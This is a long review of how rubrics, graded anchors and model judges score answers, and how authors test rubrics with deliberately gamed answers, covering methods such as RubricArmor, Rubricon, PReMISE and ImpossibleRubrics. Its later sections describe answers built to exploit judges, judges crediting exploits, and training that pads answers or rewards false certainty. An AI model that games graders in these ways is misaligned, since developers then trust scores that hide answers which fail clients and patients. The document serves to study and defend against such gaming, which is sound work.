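Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic (each criterion is scored separately), specific to the topic, and used with exemplars, rater training or both. Because training usually includes work on exemplars, the review does not show how much exemplars contribute on their own.

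Bouwer and colleagues better isolated the effect of the examples by giving raters no training. They randomly assigned 36 undergraduates to one of three scoring methods. Some gave an overall mark from 1 to 10 with five general criteria in mind. Others compared each letter with the five benchmark texts, which had scores from 70 to 130. The rest completed a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. Each rater scored 34 letters about one of two promotions.

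| Method | Reliability of one rater, sweets | Reliability of one rater, Smurfs | Variation due to pupils | Variation due to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 0.48 | 0.60 | 23% | 35% |
| Benchmark texts | 0.64 | 0.48 | 33% | 8% |
| Checklist | 0.64 | 0.54 | 28% | 8% |

The reliability figures measure how consistently raters distinguish better letters from worse ones. Benchmark texts produced more reliable ratings than overall marks did on one task and less reliable ratings on the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only four to seven raters for each combination of task and method, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

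Two raters can rank letters identically but differ in severity, with one giving an average letter a 7 and the other a 5. Such differences accounted for much of the variation in overall marks but little of the variation in scores given with benchmark texts. The checklist did equally well without example texts, although its scores depended more on which letter the pupil had been asked to write. Anchors may therefore matter most for holistic scores, where raters have little else to go on for judging what a number means.

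A second experiment tested whether raters can use one set of anchors for several tasks, which would save a lot of work. After 15 minutes of training, ten undergraduates scored 120 letters using benchmark texts from one of the two promotions. Their combined scores were about as reliable for letters about the other promotion (0.90 and 0.92 for the two sets of benchmarks) as for letters about the same one (0.92 and 0.91). For letters advising another child on how to get good grades, reliability fell to 0.87 with one set and 0.84 with the other, and only the second drop was statistically significant. Raters always scored the advice letters last, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

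Anchors probably transfer less well for professional work than for children's writing. Two persuasive letters by children can be good in much the same way, but the quality of legal advice may depend on a fact that appears in only one case. For example, if a client has nine days left before a deadline, an anchor from another deadline question can show how plainly the answer should warn the client, but not how many days are left.

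### How the choice of anchors moves scores

Judges given the same rubric but different anchors can apply different standards. In *Operationalizing the Rubric*, Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003) had raters score writing by 317 pupils in grade 3, 180 in grade 5 and 172 in grade 8. Six or seven raters scored each grade's writing using anchors from that grade alone. Another 12 scored writing from all three grades using anchors drawn from across them. All the raters used the same rubric, but their assessments of the writing's quality depended on the anchors. Osborn Popp and colleagues call the anchors the rubric's operational definition, in that they determine what its words mean in practice.

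Their later journal article, *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), reports that the two sets of anchors led to differences in both the size and the rank order of the ratings. The change in size is easy to understand, because the best essay in grade 3 looks less impressive beside good work from grade 8. The change in rank order is more troubling, because subtracting a few points from everyone's score cannot correct it. Different anchors may have led raters to attend to different features. However, the two conditions used different groups of raters, and the researchers presumed without proving that the differences came from the anchors rather than from one group rating more severely.

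AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to take anchors from an old model's answers, a new model's answers or professionals' own work. Each source could give a different average score and perhaps a different ranking of models. A benchmark that publishes its rubric but not its anchors therefore leaves out part of its scoring standard.

### Agreement without validity

Anchors can make judges more consistent without making them right. Sadler (1989) notes that judgements may be consistent over time or between judges and "still be off-target." If every high-scoring anchor is long and has neat headings, judges trained on the set may all learn to reward length and headings. They would then agree closely on the score for a polished but weak answer, and that score would be too high.

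Jonsson and Svingby found that rubrics can improve reliability but do not make judgements valid by themselves. A rubric's format can even encourage raters to make the same error. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large testing programme for narrative writing in which raters used a grid of criteria and quality levels. The grid led raters to score in a pattern that researchers would usually interpret as a halo effect, where an impression of one quality influences the scores for others.

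The results from Bouwer and colleagues also don't settle the question of validity. Benchmark scores correlated with overall marks at 0.90 for one task and 0.83 for the other, and with checklist scores at 0.86 and 0.62. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the methods measure much the same thing. But the correlations would also be high if all three methods over-rewarded fluent prose. To test for that, an evaluator would need an outside check, such as whether the letter persuaded the company.

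A scoring guide from the State of Oregon tells raters of school writing to overlook distracting errors in grammar and sentence fluency when they judge a pupil's ideas. People who judge language models' writing usually need the opposite warning, because fluent prose can distract them from errors such as a wrong deadline. In both cases, an anchor can show judges how to assess content separately from the quality of the prose.

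### Graded examples in a model judge's prompt

Developers can anchor a model judge without changing the underlying model by putting a few graded answers in its prompt, a technique called few-shot calibration. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) builds this technique into a software framework that scores each criterion with a separate request to the judge. It balances the examples between passes and fails so that they don't bias the judge toward passing most answers.

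Rao and Callison-Burch tested the use of examples on answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 true-or-false criteria. Gemini-3-Flash matched the human verdict in 78.0% of 819 cases without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim that the gain is statistically significant, because several verdicts concern the same student's answer and so are not independent. In an earlier study, a much smaller model trained on graded answers from the same collection reached 86.8%.

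A second test used 80 chatbot conversations and six criteria, including factual accuracy, helpfulness and naturalness. Each run produced 480 verdicts:

| Judge | Accuracy with three graded examples | Change when the examples are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | -0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | -2.7 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.4% | +2.1 points |

The examples helped one judge slightly, made almost no difference to another and may have hurt the weakest. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, and the largest change was about 13 verdicts, so chance could account for all three results. The choice of judge mattered far more than the examples did, as the best and worst judges were 41 points apart. The reference labels are also questionable, because a language model generated both the conversations and the labels. A second round of annotation on 50 conversations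 agreed with the labels only moderately well (a kappa of 0.69).

In a separate run without examples, Gemini-3-Flash correctly identified 70% of responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A judge that misses most overlong answers could let a model pad its answers during training. Anchors could help by including an overlong answer with the unnecessary passages marked, though a general set of examples might not include one.

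*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) used expert-graded answers as anchors in a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. For each task used in scoring, experts read an answer by GPT-5 without knowing its source, marked every criterion as met or unmet, and explained each verdict. Senior experts checked the marking. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the task, the rubric and the graded answer before scoring another model's answer. Preparing the anchors took so much expert time that the researchers did it for only 245 of the tasks.

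Liu and colleagues measured how well the judge matched experts by subtracting their rate of disagreement from their rate of agreement. The result was 52.0%, which means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. They say this is significantly better than a judge without examples, but they give no figure for that judge alongside the claim, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

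Their design is also limited because it gives the judge only one graded answer per task, which shows either a pass or a fail on each criterion but not both. If GPT-5 gave the right filing deadline, for example, the anchor shows what earns the points but not which near misses to reject. The balanced examples in *Autorubric* avoid this limitation.

A graded answer to the same question can help a judge by supplying facts it lacked as well as by calibrating its scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, simply showing the judge a reference answer improved the model trained with that judge. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare three judges with the same rubric. The first would see no example, the second the example without its scores, and the third the example with scores and reasons. Only an advantage for the third judge over the second would show that the grading itself helps.

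Graded answers can also help correct a judge's scores afterward. Rao and Callison-Burch describe RULERS, a method that uses more than 200 labelled examples per dataset to learn how to convert a judge's scores into ones closer to human scores. This can correct the scores of a judge that is consistently too generous. But a conversion that uses only the total score cannot separate a sound answer from a flawed one with the same total.

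### A polished answer with a low score

The anchors most relevant to the form-substance gap are those in which appearance and quality point in opposite directions. The two filing-deadline answers make such a pair. With the rewritten criterion A and a 5-point penalty for the false deadline, an expert might annotate them like this:

| Criterion (invented example) | Polished answer: 3/10 | Short answer: 8/10 |
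|---|---|---|
| A. States that the deadline is nine days away (2) | 0. It discusses time limits at length but gives the wrong one. | 2. One plain sentence is enough. |
| B. Names the elements of the claim (3) | 3. All are there. The headings earn nothing extra. | 3. All are there, without headings. |
| C. Discusses remedies (2) | 2. Clear and accurate. | 0. Missing, but the client can ask about this next week. |
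| D. Notes weak evidence (2) | 2. Says openly that the evidence may not be enough. | 2. Calls the evidence thin. No softer wording is needed. |
| E. Recommends next steps (1) | 1. Item F already covers the harm done by the delay. | 1. Tells the client to file now. |
| F. Tells the client that there is more time than nine days (-5) | -5. A client who believes there is a year will lose the claim. | 0. |

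The notes explain what earned credit and what did not. Without the note on criterion A, a judge might assume that the long discussion of time limits deserved credit. The note on criterion E prevents a judge from deducting points twice for the same mistake.

This pair could teach the wrong lesson on its own, though. A judge that sees one polished answer with a low score and one plain answer with a high score might conclude that polish is bad. The author can prevent this by adding a version of each answer with the other deadline, adjusting the advice to match:

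| Score under the same rubric | Right deadline | Wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| Short answer | 8/10 | 1/10 |

Changing the deadline changes the score by seven points in both rows. The polished answer scores two points more than the short one in both columns, but only because it discusses remedies. A judge comparing all four answers can see that neither length nor headings explain the scores. Real answers are preferable as anchors, but if a collection has no short answer with the wrong deadline, the author can edit a real answer to make one.

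Neither *Autorubric* nor *Xpertbench* tested a set like this. *Autorubric* balanced its examples by verdict, but such a set could still consist of long answers that pass and short ones that fail. *Xpertbench* used whatever answers GPT-5 had written. A direct test would give one judge the four matched anchors and another judge four ordinary ones, then compare both judges' verdicts on new answers with lawyers' verdicts. The new answers should include different kinds of error, or the test would show only that the judge had learned to look for deadlines.

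### Other good approaches and newer answers

Even a well-annotated anchor shows only one way to do the job. The short answer protects the claim by telling the client to file it in court within nine days. Another lawyer might advise asking the other side to sign an agreement suspending the deadline, and filing only if they refuse. That can be sound advice where the law allows such agreements, as long as the client still has enough time to file. A judge with only one high-scoring anchor might mark the second answer down for differing from it.

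The rubric's author can fix this by including at least two high-scoring anchors that reach the goal by different routes, with a note on what they share. In this example, both preserve the claim beyond the ninth day. The author should also include a bad version of the alternative, such as advice to wait two weeks for a signature, so that judges don't give credit for merely mentioning an agreement.

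Anchors also become outdated as models improve. An answer that was outstanding when experts chose it may later be ordinary, leaving judges with nothing to help them tell the best new answers apart. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, GPT-5 scored 58.7%, while the best model tested scored 66.2%. The anchors still show what satisfies a criterion that GPT-5 met, but they are less useful for judging the finer differences between stronger models.

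New answers can also have new kinds of flaws. In the training experiments described earlier, additive rewards produced answers several times longer than the untrained model's. Anchors from before training would include no answers like these, so the judge would have no example of how much to deduct.

Replacing all the anchors at once would solve these problems but could change the standard, as Osborn Popp and colleagues' results suggest. If the new top anchor is much better than the old one, the same answer may score lower this year than last. It is safer to keep some of the old anchors, have experts score old and new ones together, and have the judge mark a sample of answers with each set. If the models rank differently under the two sets, the developer should rescore the older models before comparing them with new ones.

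## Testing a rubric with deliberately gamed answers

Overrides and anchors both start from existing answers. For example, a criterion about the wrong defendant enters the rubric only after an answer has made that mistake and an expert has noticed it. The rubric's author can find such gaps earlier by writing a gamed answer, one designed to earn full marks but still fail the client.

### From a gamed answer to a repaired rubric

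The procedure has five steps:

1. The author writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion and fail the task.
2. The usual judge scores it. If it loses points, the author revises it and tries again.
3. Someone who has not seen the rubric reads the question and the answer, and confirms that the defect is real and would matter to the client.
4. The author changes the rubric so that the answer loses points.
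5. The judge rescores a set of sound answers, including some that take an unusual approach, to check that they still do well.

To test the filing-deadline rubric with the rewritten criterion A and the 5-point penalty, the author writes an answer that covers every item and correctly gives nine days, but tells the client to meet the deadline by posting a letter to the other side. The answer scores 10/10. A lawyer who hasn't seen the rubric confirms that a letter does not stop the deadline from running, so a client who follows the advice loses the claim.

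The answer passed criterion E because E requires only next steps. The table shows three attempts to repair the criterion. The last column covers a sound answer that includes every item but takes the alternative route described earlier, an agreement to suspend the deadline, with filing as the fallback.

| Criterion E (invented example) | Gamed answer | Short answer | Agreement answer |
|---|---|---|---|
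| "Recommends next steps" (1 point) | 10/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| "Tells the client to file in court within nine days" (1 point) | 9/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| The same wording (5 points) | 9/14 | 12/14 | 9/14 |
| "Advises filing in court by the ninth day, or a signed agreement with filing as the fallback" (5 points) | 9/14 | 12/14 | 14/14 |

The first repair lowers the gamed answer's score but leaves it ahead of the short answer. Raising the weight to five points fixes that, but a strict judge would still score the agreement answer no higher than the gamed one. The fifth step matters because the author would discover this only by rescoring sound answers.

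### Judge errors and missing criteria

Before fixing anything, the rubric's author needs to know why the gamed answer passed. An expert can find out by marking the answer by hand against each criterion. If the expert agrees with every verdict, as with the letter to the other side, the rubric needs a new or stricter criterion.

If the expert disagrees with a verdict, the judge made a mistake. Suppose a gamed answer gives a deadline of nine days in one paragraph and a year in another, and the judge wrongly credits criterion A. The author should split or clarify the criterion, add an anchor that shows the near miss, or change the judge. Adding another criterion about deadlines would not help much, because the same judge could misread that one too.

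Yu and colleagues, whose gates for visual questions were discussed earlier, tested their judge with 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The judge was accurate on ordinary answers, but it wrongly gave credit to 1.5% of irrelevant answers, 5.6% of plausible but wrong ones, 11.5% of answers that never committed to a conclusion, and 18.0% of answers written to exploit the judge.

Two safeguards kept that last figure from being higher. The model extracted a value from the answer without seeing the expected value, and a program rather than the model compared the two. The error rate on the exploiting answers rose to 22.4% when the model could see the expected values, and to 21.2% without the program. Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed in either case, so a routine accuracy check would have missed both weaknesses. For a legal rubric, the grader could copy out the filing date given in the answer,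 and a program could compare it with the correct date.

### An early test of automated essay scoring

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE examination for graduate school applicants, tested its own essay-scoring software this way. In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited writing experts to make e-rater fail. The program scored essays from measurable features of the writing. The experts received detailed information about how it worked, then wrote essays that they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays, and the gap between their scores and the program's showed how large its errors were.

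The experts were better at getting e-rater to score essays too high than too low. One contestant wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and received the top score. The study warned against using e-rater as the only scorer in a high-stakes exam.

Language models would probably catch that trick, because they read an essay's content in a way that e-rater could not. The study's design remains more useful than its result, because the attackers knew the scoring method and trained people decided what each essay deserved. Recent automated versions keep the informed attacker but mostly replace the human judges with models.

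### What small edits reveal before training

A rubric author can also learn a lot from small changes to ordinary answers. Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one kind of edit at a time, and measured how the reward changed with additive scoring, with the original criteria in groups, and with ProRubric.

| Edit to the answer | Additive | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
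|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | -0.4 | +0.6 | -3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed each reward by about one point, so additive scoring hardly distinguished an answer that had lost its key recommendation from one that had only been reworded. If the effects can be summed, an answer that dropped the recommendation and named one extra item would gain 6.4 points. This incentive was visible before training, and training then raised coverage and lowered appropriateness.

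The test also exposes weaknesses in the remedies. Under ProRubric, the gain from naming an item cancels the loss from dropping the key advice. Plain grouping penalised the missing advice no better than additive scoring did, probably because many of the affected groups had already failed and had no points left to lose. A designer can then change the rubric or the scoring rule and test the same edits again, which costs far less than a training run.

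### Automating the attack and the repair

Experts cannot write gamed answers for thousands of training prompts, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models for the entire process. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone, then alternates between attacking and repairing it for up to seven rounds. It stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

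An attack succeeds if the judge passes the answer on every criterion and a separate model call confirms that the alleged defect is present and does substantial harm. The separate call receives the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric. In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital.

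A repair must also make the gamed answer fail at least one criterion in the new rubric, and it must pass a model's check that the new criteria catch the defect without losing or duplicating valid ones. RubricArmor keeps a record of earlier attacks and repairs so that a new repair is less likely to undo an old one.

These acceptance conditions are weaker than the five-step procedure. The gamed answer only has to lose some points. In a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, it could fail one, keep 80% of the score and still outscore an honest answer that fails two. The reviewer also reads the criteria without using them to score sound answers, so an overly strict repair could be accepted.

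Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known or judged to be better. The pairs covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety. They counted a rubric as correct on a pair if it gave the better answer the higher score, and as half correct if it scored the two equally.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy over nine sets |
|---|---|
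| Written directly from the question | 70.11% |
| ChasingTail (refines criteria by comparing strong answers) | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor, defects described but no answer written | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, answers written with no aim to deceive | 72.80% |
| RubricArmor in full | 77.09% |

ChasingTail was the best of the competing methods. RubricArmor beat directly written rubrics on all nine sets, and also beat them when other models wrote the rubrics or judged the answers. Some of those gains were small. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, accuracy on one group of tests rose only from 85.40% to 86.29%.

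The third and fourth rows suggest that a model benefits from writing an actual bad answer. Asking it to imagine what might be wrong with its own rubric added only 1.6 points. But both reduced versions also skipped the step in which a model confirms the defect, so part of the full method's advantage may come from that check. On a set of difficult chat questions, both did worse than the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers.

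### Agreement with professional rubrics

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, come closer to professional work. Their method drafts five rubrics for each task, picks the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then looks for missing criteria. Two of its steps use answers written for the purpose:

- In negative probing, the model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to catch.
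- In completeness probing, it tries to write an answer that meets every criterion, to see what a good answer would still need.

In both cases, a reviewer that sees only the task and the answer lists the faults or omissions, and another model call writes criteria for any that the rubric does not cover. A pruning step then removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy and criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one.

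To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight models' answers to each task with the generated rubric and with the experts' rubric, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best competing method | Rubricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 28 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| PRBench (law, finance) | 656 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 1,704 | 0.365 | 0.388 |
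| ACE (consumer tasks) | 80 | 0.333 | 0.385 |

Rubricon led on all four, but a correlation around 0.4 or 0.5 means its rankings often differed from the experts'. The model that wrote the rubrics also had some help from professionals: an expert's step-by-step reasoning on PRBench and a physician's example answer on HealthBench.

The results after each step help separate the effect of probing from that of the other steps. Negative probing raised the average correlation across the four benchmarks from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain from any single step in the first round. On PRBench, the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.471. Completeness probing then raised the average to 0.395, pruning raised it to 0.408, and a second round raised it to 0.428.

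These figures are cumulative, so they do not show how the finished rubrics would have scored without negative probing. A later step might have found some of the same gaps. Agreement with experts' rubrics is also an awkward way to judge probing, because adding a criterion for a serious fault that the experts overlooked improves the rubric but may reduce its agreement with theirs.

### Training on the repaired rubrics

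Yang and colleagues used their rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 ordinary requests from chatbot users. They compared the results with those from directly written rubrics and three competing methods. Across three benchmarks of general requests, RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

ChasingTail did slightly better than RubricArmor in only two comparisons, both of plain win rates on the 7-billion-parameter model. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, where ChasingTail's win rate was 39.99% and RubricArmor's was 39.64%. After an adjustment for length, RubricArmor led by 33.64% to 31.89%. It led every comparison that adjusted for length or style, so its advantage probably does not come from padding.

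The same trained models also did better on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the medical benchmark, although they had not trained on medical rubrics. Their scores, averaged over five qualities, were 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than the untrained models' scores, while the best competing method in each case gained 1.4 to 1.9 points.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on HealthBench prompts. On 500 held-out prompts, the model scored 0.739 on the physicians' criteria when trained with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 when trained with rubrics from RRD, a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. Two other judges found a similar difference. The experiment compared two complete methods, so it does not show how much of the gain came from using gamed answers.

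The medical results also don't establish whether patients would be better off. Earlier experiments showed that HealthBench scores can rise without better answers, and neither study had physicians directly compare the trained models' medical answers.

### When the right answer is that nobody can tell

Professionals often have to say that the evidence does not support the conclusion a client wants. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests whether model-written rubrics reward that honesty. Its 169 questions press for a firm conclusion, but each comes with a small set of documents that cannot support one. A certificate for each question lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it may not make. The model writes the rubric without access to the certificate.

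One question requires a single, unhedged percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no probability of benefit. An answer written to exploit the rubric asserted 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents cannot supply a number, scored 36.

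Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. With the same attacker and judge throughout, the exploitation rate on 150 questions ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen because they had already defeated at least two of three reference models, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45, so an author who knows what the evidence allows can write a rubric that resists these attacks.

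A general warning helped less. When the researchers told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence, exploitation rates on the 45 hard questions fell from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

Whether a model writes an exploitable rubric also depends partly on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, and for 27 of those questions, only some of the six could be exploited. A developer therefore can't test a few of a model's rubrics and assume the rest are equally safe.

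The certificates themselves needed repair. One early certificate forbade claiming that vitamin D reduces deaths but accepted a confident claim that it doesn't, though the evidence supported neither. The team changed the certificate to forbid both. Someone repairing a rubric can make the same mistake by penalising "You will win this claim" while giving credit for "You will lose it" when the evidence supports neither.

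The benchmark also includes 48 questions that look similar but do have supported answers. Without these controls, a rubric could do well by always rewarding refusal, even though a refusal would be useless to a client whose question has an answer.

### Who confirms that the answer is bad

In RubricArmor, one model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defect, repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. A different model scores the answers. The call that confirms the defect cannot see the rubric, but it uses the same model as the attack, so it has the same gaps in knowledge. If the model wrongly treats a letter to the other side as stopping the deadline, it won't write a gamed answer with that defect or recognise the defect in someone else's answer. It may also report a defect in a sound answer and then confirm its own error.

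The result can depend heavily on which model confirms the exploits. Qin and colleagues took 45 gamed answers with their scores and had three models decide which answers broke the certificate. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models each confirmed all 15 exploits that Opus 5 had identified, plus many more. All three models relied on the same certificates, some of which had gaps, so the study does not show which figure is closest to the truth.

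In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) use models from different companies as attacker, judge and verifier. For each criterion, the attacker writes answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The verifier, which sees neither the score nor the attack strategy, decides whether a high-scoring answer is genuine. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier identifies as exploits.

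Roy and colleagues also compared the verifier's judgments with the majority view of three people, who confirmed 72.7% of the exploits it had identified. More than a quarter of the supposed exploits were therefore probably acceptable answers, and changing the rubric in response to every one would sometimes make it worse. For a legal or medical rubric, the safest use of an expert's limited time may be to confirm defects before anyone acts on them, since that takes less work than writing the attacks.

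Their results also show why agreement between judges does not protect against gamed answers. The rubrics below are designed to be reused across many questions. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% |
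| PReMISE after repair | 0.519 | 36.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

Judges agreed almost equally well on AgentEval and Inverse CAI, but attacks succeeded far more often against one than the other. Auto-Rubric had the worst agreement and the lowest rate of successful attacks. Roy and colleagues suggest that the detailed wording of PReMISE's criteria gave attackers a precise target. They closed the loopholes but kept the detail.

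### Repairs that make a rubric worse

Each time a gamed answer scores well, the rubric's author is tempted to add another criterion. Rubricon's rubrics for PRBench grew from an average of 21.3 criteria to 38.8 over two rounds, even after pruning, while the experts' own rubrics averaged 16.6. A longer rubric takes more effort to apply and gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Under additive scoring, the decisive criteria also count for a smaller share of the total.

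Length alone does not explain Rubricon's results. Its finished rubrics had about 32 criteria and a correlation of 0.428 with the experts' rankings, while simply merging its five draft rubrics produced 103 criteria on average and a correlation of 0.402. Repairs also need not make a rubric much longer. RubricArmor's rubrics grew only from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, because many repairs made an existing criterion more exact.

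Roy and colleagues limit a repaired criterion to 150 words and two clauses against gaming. Permitted repairs include splitting a criterion, capping its score, adding an example of a false positive, and stating that strength elsewhere cannot make up for a particular failure. They accept a repair only if it lowers the fool rate on separate test data and keeps any loss of agreement between judges within a chosen limit. Loosening that limit lowered the fool rate further, to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

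New criteria can also penalise good answers. In one of Rubricon's medical examples, a user's friend has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe after eating peanuts. An answer by Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies anaphylaxis and tells the user to call an ambulance immediately. The physicians' rubric scored it above a more cautious answer by Gemini 2.5 Flash. But one of Rubricon's added criteria requires that an answer "does not state with absolute certainty" whether the condition is anaphylaxis, which could lower the better answer's score. After Rubricon added its criteria, but before pruning, agreement with the physicians' ranking on this task fell from 0.613 to 0.420.

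That criterion came from one of the unused draft rubrics, not from a gamed answer, but repairing a rubric after an attack can do the same damage. Rubricon's pruning is only a partial safeguard because it uses a strong model's answers as a stand-in for sound ones. For professional work, a better test set would contain expert-approved answers that take several legitimate approaches to each question.

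### Attacks that nobody tries

An attacker may fail to break a rubric only because it has run out of attacks to try. RubricArmor stopped revising more than half of its rubrics because it had gone three rounds without an accepted repair. A model with better legal or medical knowledge, or a training run that produces many thousands of answers, might still exploit them.

Using a second attacker is a reasonable check. In the ImpossibleRubrics study, GPT-5.5 exploited 15 of the 45 rubrics that Claude Opus 5 had written for the hard questions, and Opus 5 itself exploited 16. The similar counts are reassuring about this pair of attackers, but both are general-purpose models that share a good deal of knowledge.

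Giving attackers different roles could widen the search. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects rubric criteria from several complementary roles, and a designer could collect attacks in the same way. For the filing-deadline question, one attacker might play an opposing lawyer looking for advice that would defeat the claim, and another a court clerk looking for reasons to reject the papers. A practising lawyer could add mistakes that real clients have made.

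Training also produces gamed answers. Developers should take the highest-scoring answers from each stage of a training run, have someone read them without the rubric, and add any confirmed failures to the test set. Otherwise, the tests will cover only tricks devised by the author or generated by a model beforehand.

RubricArmor's headline result is its accuracy in picking the better answer from existing pairs, few of which involve advising a client or patient. Accuracy on such pairs does not measure resistance to new attacks. In the study by Roy and colleagues, repairs cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% but barely changed accuracy in predicting human preferences, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%. To learn whether a repaired legal rubric is harder to game, an evaluator would have to give it to a new attacker and have lawyers who have not seen the rubric read the highest-scoring answers.
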